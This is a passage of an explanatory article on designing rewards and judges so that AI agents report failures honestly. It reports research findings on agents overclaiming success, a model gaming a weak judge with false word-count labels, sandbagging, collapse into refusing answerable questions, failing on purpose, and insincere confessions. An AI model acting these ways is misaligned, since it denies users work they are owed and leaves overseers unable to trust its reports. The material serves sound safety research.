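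If an agent again completes 80 of 100 tasks, a judge with GPT-5.5's error rates on software would pass about 36 of the successes and four of the failures. A judge with Claude Opus 4.6's rates would pass about 66 of the successes and 14 of the failures. About one pass in ten would be wrong with the stricter judge and one in six with the more lenient one. But the stricter judge would reject about 44 good runs, while the more lenient one would reject about 14.

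Which judge is better depends on the use. When a system has many attempts to choose from, losing some good ones may not matter. In monitoring, the stricter judge would send 60 of the 100 runs to a human reviewer, most of them correct. In training, the policy gets no more reward for a rejected success than for a real failure. A false rejection can also lead to a harmful retry. For example, retrying a refund that went through could pay the customer twice.

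### Claims that no record can settle

Kumar and colleagues describe a limit that neither a better judge nor a stricter one can overcome. If two situations require different verdicts but give the judge the same input, whatever verdict it gives will be wrong in one of them.

Suppose a shop has processed a refund, but the bank won't decide until overnight whether to accept the payment. Today's records are the same whether or not the bank later rejects it, so a judge can't use them to tell which refunds will fail. If 95 of 100 such refunds arrive, the judge will let five failures through if it passes them all, or reject 95 successes if it fails them all. The developer can wait for the bank's answer or let the judge return "unresolved".

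The judge can still check whether the report goes beyond the evidence, for example by saying that the money has already reached the customer's card.

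## Can a reward make an honest report of failure pay?

A developer can reward an honest report of failure more than a false claim of success. How large that reward must be depends on how often the judge catches false claims. If it is too large, the agent scores higher by giving up early, or even by reporting failure when it succeeded. Scoring the report separately from the task avoids part of this problem. Several research teams have tested such rewards, but mostly on question answering, where there are no actions to report.

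### What an admission has to earn

Suppose an agent knows that it failed. If it claims success and the judge believes it, it earns 1. The judge catches a false claim with probability $d$, and the agent then loses $k$. An admission of failure earns $h$. The expected reward for the false claim is

$$(1-d)\cdot 1 - d\,k = 1-d(1+k)$$

so admitting failure pays if $h > 1-d(1+k)$.

If the judge catches 30% of false claims and there is no penalty, the reward for admitting failure, $h$, has to be above 0.7 for an admission to score better on average than a false claim. With a penalty of 1, $h$ only has to be above 0.4. Under an ordinary pass-or-fail score, an admission earns nothing, so the penalty would have to be more than 2.33.

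A better judge also lowers the threshold. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a coding agent's report with the record of the run. In a sample of real reports, it flagged 87% of the unfaithful claims. The model it runs on, GPT-6 Astra, flagged 60% when simply asked to find them. If these rates held for an agent making a single false claim, and flagged claims carried no penalty, an admission would have to earn more than 0.13 with the detector and 0.40 with the simple request. But none of these agents had trained against the detector. If a policy learned to word its false claims so that the detector caught only 30% of them, the threshold would rise to 0.7.

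### When giving up pays better than trying

A high reward for admissions can make hard tasks not worth attempting. Suppose trying succeeds with probability $p$ and costs effort $e$, and the agent honestly admits any failure. Trying earns $p+(1-p)h-e$ on average, and giving up at once earns $h$. Trying therefore pays only if

$$p(1-h) > e$$

With $p=0.1$ and $e=0.05$, the left side is 0.06 when $h$ is 0.4, so the agent keeps trying. When $h$ is 0.7, the left side is 0.03 and the agent gives up.

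In this example, $h$ has to stay below 0.5. With a penalty of 1, a reward of $h = 0.45$ makes the agent both honest and willing to try. Without a penalty, no value of $h$ works, because honesty requires $h$ to be above 0.7, so the developer needs to add a penalty or use a better judge.

Penalties do harm when the judge wrongly rejects good work. If it rejects a share $f$ of true claims, a true claim earns $1-f(1+k)$ on average. In the test by Rahman and colleagues, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 55% of correct software runs and missed 18% of failed ones. With no penalty, a true claim would earn an average of 0.45 and a false one 0.18. If $h$ were 0.3, an agent would earn more by reporting honestly whether it had succeeded or failed, but at 0.5 an agent that had succeeded would earn more by reporting a failure. The hard task would not be worth trying even if admissions earned nothing, because a 10%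 chance of earning 0.45 is worth less than the effort.

### What such rewards do in training

These calculations assume an agent that weighs its expected rewards. Training instead changes a policy in small steps, and the result can be different.

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested a similar comparison. In one task, a model says whether a Python function is correct. The answer "correct" always earns $b$, even if the function has a bug. The answer "buggy" earns $r$, but only if the model also supplies an input on which the function fails. If the model finds such an input with probability $p$, the honest answer to a buggy function earns more on average when $pr/b$ is above 1. Across seven settings, which also included logic puzzles and school mathematics, the honest answer never died out in a run where this ratio was above 1.

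Too large a reward for the honest answer caused a different error, in which models reported bugs in correct programs. When $pr/b$ was 3, two code models called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct after training, down from 80% and 74% before. When it was 2, they finished at 79% and 78%.

A generous reward may be needed only at first. On the harder logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov first trained a model with a reward for checked answers alone, then switched to a lower reward, slightly below the original threshold. The model stayed at least 67% honest in three runs. Models trained on the lower reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15% honest, and ended between 20% and 47%.

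Training can also teach a model to stop trying. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied a common rule that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. Under this rule, an agent that knows its chance of being right should answer whenever that chance exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. They trained a small Qwen model on a mix of easy and hard trivia questions on which answering everything would lose points overall.

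In all three runs, the median probability of answering a held-out set of 500 easy questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When forced to answer, the model still got 94% to 97% of them right. Meanwhile, its average reward rose from below zero to zero, so the training curve showed an improvement. When Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions alone, the median stayed at 1.000, so the model had evidently generalized from the hard questions to the easy ones.

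A KL penalty for moving away from the starting model did not prevent the collapse. If $a$ is the probability of answering, the reward and the penalty both act on it in proportion to $a(1-a)$. When $a$ falls to 0.001, both are about 250 times weaker than at 0.5, so they do little to pull the model back. A larger model also collapsed and took more than 6,000 steps to recover.

*KARL* (2026) describes a similar "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups of responses contain only wrong answers and abstentions. The abstentions in these groups always score above average, so the model learns to abstain before it has found out how to answer.

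*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) treats a fixed reward for stopping as a way to adjust how often a model gives up. In practice, a small change in the reward can have a large effect. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) reports training runs with TruthRL, a method that sets separate rewards for right answers, abstentions and wrong answers. When abstaining earned the same reward as a wrong answer, −1, the models answered nearly everything. Raising the reward for abstaining to −0.9 sharply reduced the share of questions they answered, and further increases up to 0 made little difference.

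One proposed remedy is to vary the reward for abstaining with the difficulty of the question. In *TIAR* (2026), that reward is 1 when all of the model's attempts at a question fail and 0 when half succeed. The reward for admitting failure would then be highest on tasks the agent can't do.

In these experiments, a model that abstains makes no attempt, or at least delivers no answer. The results are therefore better evidence about models that give up early than about agents that try, fail and then have to report the failure.

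### A separate score for the report

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* points out that reinforcement learning often gives an agent's whole run a single reward. Suppose instead that credit for the task doesn't depend on what the report says, and that the agent gets a separate bonus if a judge accepts the report as truthful. If the judge accepts true reports more often than false ones, honest reporting earns more on average, however small the bonus is. The bonus gives the agent no reason to quit, because it is the same for an honest success and an honest failure. In the earlier example, trying is worthwhile whenever $p$ exceeds $e$, which it does at 0.1 to 0.05.

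OpenAI's confessions, which Joglekar and colleagues introduced in 2025, work in a similar way. After the model answers, it writes a second output that reports what a good answer had to achieve, whether its answer met each objective, and any uncertainties or conflicts. A judge scores this confession only for honesty. The model keeps the reward for its answer even if it confesses to cheating.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect honest confessions to get more reward than lies, even with an unreliable judge. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem and a 50% chance of tricking the grader. Cheating on the answer then gets more reward on average. A lie in the confession might also succeed half the time, but an honest admission can point to the exact trick. If the judge can verify that admission more than half the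 time, confessing honestly gets more reward than lying.

They tested this by training a model against a deliberately weak judge. The task was to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, such as a chef's letter about trying tennis with alternating sentences of 12 and 18 words. The judge counted badly, and the model learned to put "(12)" after sentences that weren't 12 words long. As training continued, the judge got worse at noticing failures in the answers. The same judge also scored the confessions, but their accuracy rose to nearly 100%. In one confession, the model admitted that it had added the numbers and still missed the required counts.

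In a later test on several types of misbehavior, confession training made the model more likely to say that the misbehavior had caused it to miss an objective. Before the training, it had said that it was unsure. Barak and colleagues also note that the confession judge works without reference answers, so developers could use the method throughout ordinary training.

Models confess less reliably when they failed because they were confused, since they may not know that anything went wrong. A fixed list of objectives can also miss a problem that nobody thought to ask about. In many comparisons, a monitor that read the confessions detected less than one that read the model's reasoning, though some of these tests were not about wrongdoing.

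A confession does not correct the original message either. Barak and colleagues describe the method as a way to report misbehavior after the fact, not to prevent it. If the kettle agent tells the customer that her refund is on its way, it keeps any reward for that message and confesses to the developer. The customer benefits only if the developer acts on the confession or has the honesty judge score the agent's message too.

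### Rewarding what a report contains

A separate score can still be badly designed. If it only deducts points for false claims, the safest report says almost nothing.

Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, ran into this problem with an agent that answers customers' questions about a referral program. They split each answer into separate factual claims and had a judge score precision and coverage. Precision, $s$, measures how well the information the agent had looked up supports the claims. Coverage, $v$, measures how many of the verifiable facts in a human operator's reply also appear in the agent's answer. The table compares three rewards.

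| Reward | Answers flagged for unsupported claims or broken rules | Responses that addressed the customer's need | Requests that got a written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 24.8% | 61.8% | 77.6% |
| Coverage only | 76.7% | 86.8% | 81.2% |
| Final version | 8.6% | 71.5% | 88.9% |

Precision alone led to short, evasive answers, and coverage alone led to many unsupported ones. The core of the final reward is

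$$s\,(0.3+0.7v)$$

If every claim is supported, a complete answer gets a reward of 1, and an answer that covers none of the operator's facts gets 0.3. The final version also includes other bonuses and penalties, some based on reviews by support staff, so this formula does not account for the whole improvement.

If the request can't be answered and the agent says so, coverage counts as at least 0.5, which raises the core reward from 0.3 to 0.65. A refusal that states no facts earns about 0.39, because its precision is capped at 0.6. This reward for refusing corresponds to $h$, the reward for an admission, but the agent can earn it only when the task really was impossible.

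Other rules discourage giving up. Handing the customer over to a human earns no reward unless the customer asked for a human or the request seemed to need no lookup. Even then, it earns less if another attempt at the same request produced a better written answer.

In live conversations, assessors found unsupported claims in 0.6% of the final agent's answers, compared with 5.0% for an agent trained to imitate a stronger model. Stoianov and colleagues did not test the exception for refusals separately, so its contribution is unknown. Their agent can only look things up, so it never has to report whether a refund it attempted went through.

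For agents that do act, Yang and colleagues propose comparing three reports of the same work: one overstated, one faithful and one over-hedged. An agent that read 25 of 40 contracts, for example, should get the same credit for the task whichever report it gives, but the three reports should get different scores.

| Report | False claims | Tells the reader what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| "I checked all 40 contracts." | 1 | No |
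| "I checked 25 contracts and have not read the other 15." | 0 | Yes |
| "I may not have checked every contract." | 0 | No |

A score that only counts false claims can't distinguish between the last two reports. A useful score also has to reward stating what the agent did and what it left undone. In one of the real cases, a coding agent said it had added a tooltip in seven places, but for one of them, a chart button, it had only written the supporting code. A faithful correction keeps the claim for the places that have the tooltip and says that the button is unfinished. Withdrawing the whole claim would hide the work the agent completed.

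Yang and colleagues have not tested the proposal, either as an evaluation or as a reward. They warn that training against an imperfect detector could teach agents to evade it.

### Asking for a probability of success

An agent is often unsure whether it succeeded. A developer can ask it to state a probability $c$ that the task is done, instead of making it choose between claiming success and admitting failure. The developer can then reward the agent with a proper scoring rule, under which stating the true probability gives the highest average reward.

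The best-known example uses the squared error. Let $y$ be 1 if the task was done and 0 if not, and let the reward be $1-(y-c)^2$. If the true probability is $p$, the expected reward is

$$1-p(1-c)^2-(1-p)c^2 = 1-(c-p)^2-p(1-p)$$

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) uses the same decomposition. The agent's stated probability $c$ affects only the term $(c-p)^2$, which is smallest when $c$ equals the true probability $p$. If the true probability is 0.7, stating 0.7 earns 0.79 on average and stating 1 earns 0.70. An agent that knows it failed earns 1 for stating 0 and nothing for stating 1. Under Leng and colleagues' PPO-C formula, stating the true probability does not always earn the highest average reward.

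The last term, $p(1-p)$, causes a problem. It is zero when success is certain and also when failure is certain, so an agent can get a perfect score by failing on purpose and saying so. Developers can prevent this by adding a reward for being right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and a weight $w$ on the squared error, an agent that states its true probability earns

$$p-w\,p(1-p)$$

on average, and one that fails on purpose and states 0 earns nothing. On a question with $p=0.3$, an honest attempt earns 0.09 if $w$ is 1 but −0.12 if $w$ is 2. In the second case, failing on purpose pays better.

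*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found this behavior in training. The table shows the accuracy of a small Qwen model after training with each of four rewards. The last column covers questions that may be missing some of their source documents.

| Reward | Easier school-type mathematics | Easier problems from a harder mathematics set | Hard questions about documents |
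|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 95.4% | 53.1% | 21.0% |
| Squared error only | About 0% | About 0% | About 0% |
| Both, $w=1$ | 95.3% | 51.1% | 20.3% |
| Both, $w=2$ | 95.3% | About 0% | 9.6% |

With the wrong weights, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. It was giving up on questions it could often have answered, even though the response looked candid. Even the larger weight did no harm where the model was nearly always right, as in the first column. With equal weights, the model kept most of its accuracy, and on the first set its stated confidence matched its accuracy well. Training on right answers alone left it overconfident.

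Che and colleagues likewise recommend giving correctness more weight than the squared error. They also recommend making the model answer every question during training and letting the developer decide afterwards which answers are too uncertain to show. With this approach, their small model improved from 43% to 69% accuracy and did not collapse into refusals. They used a trained readout to get the confidence from the model's internal state, so they did not test whether the model would state it in words.

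Both experiments used questions with known answers. If an LLM judge supplies $y$, the same rule rewards the agent for predicting the judge's verdict. When the judge passes 70% of false claims, an agent that knows it failed gets the highest expected reward by stating a 70% chance of success. A proper scoring rule therefore can't correct for a judge that passes false claims.

### Checking the admissions too

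All these designs need someone or something to decide whether a report is true. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) show how this can fail when a model writes the rubric. They gave language models a question and documents that could not answer it, and had the models write a rubric for grading responses. One question asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents reported no trials on preventing infection, and one rubric treated this as a probability of zero. An unsupported answer of "0.0%" scored 100 out of 100, while an honest statement that the documents give no such number scored 36.

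Across 11 rubric writers, an attacking model found a dishonest answer that scored at least as well as the honest one in 8% to 26% of 150 cases. With rubrics based on the researchers' own lists of permitted and forbidden claims, it found none in 45 especially difficult cases. The rates are uncertain because changing only the model that checked for dishonesty moved one rubric writer's rate on those difficult cases from 33% to 76%.

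This is consistent with the results on confessions. The rubrics required a definite number, so the honest answer lost points for not giving one. A confession judge scores only whether the admission is true, which is often easier to check. To check an agent's confession, the judge will still need evidence such as the refund tool's error message.

Models may also learn to make a show of candor, admitting faults because admissions score well. The o3 experiments showed that honesty can depend on what a model believes its grader favors. In Barak and colleagues' tests, confession training had little effect when the model had not misbehaved, so there was no sign that it had learned to confess to everything. But on tests of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, the confessions seemed to get worse. In most of these cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not explicitly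 say it had done so to avoid a rule against deploying models that scored too well.

Developers can check for insincere admissions of failure by including tasks the agent can complete and seeing whether it still reports failure. The benchmark by Qin and colleagues includes 48 answerable questions for a similar purpose, 36 of which look like the impossible ones. If a reward favors admissions of failure on both answerable and impossible questions, it reinforces the wording of an admission whether or not the admission is true.
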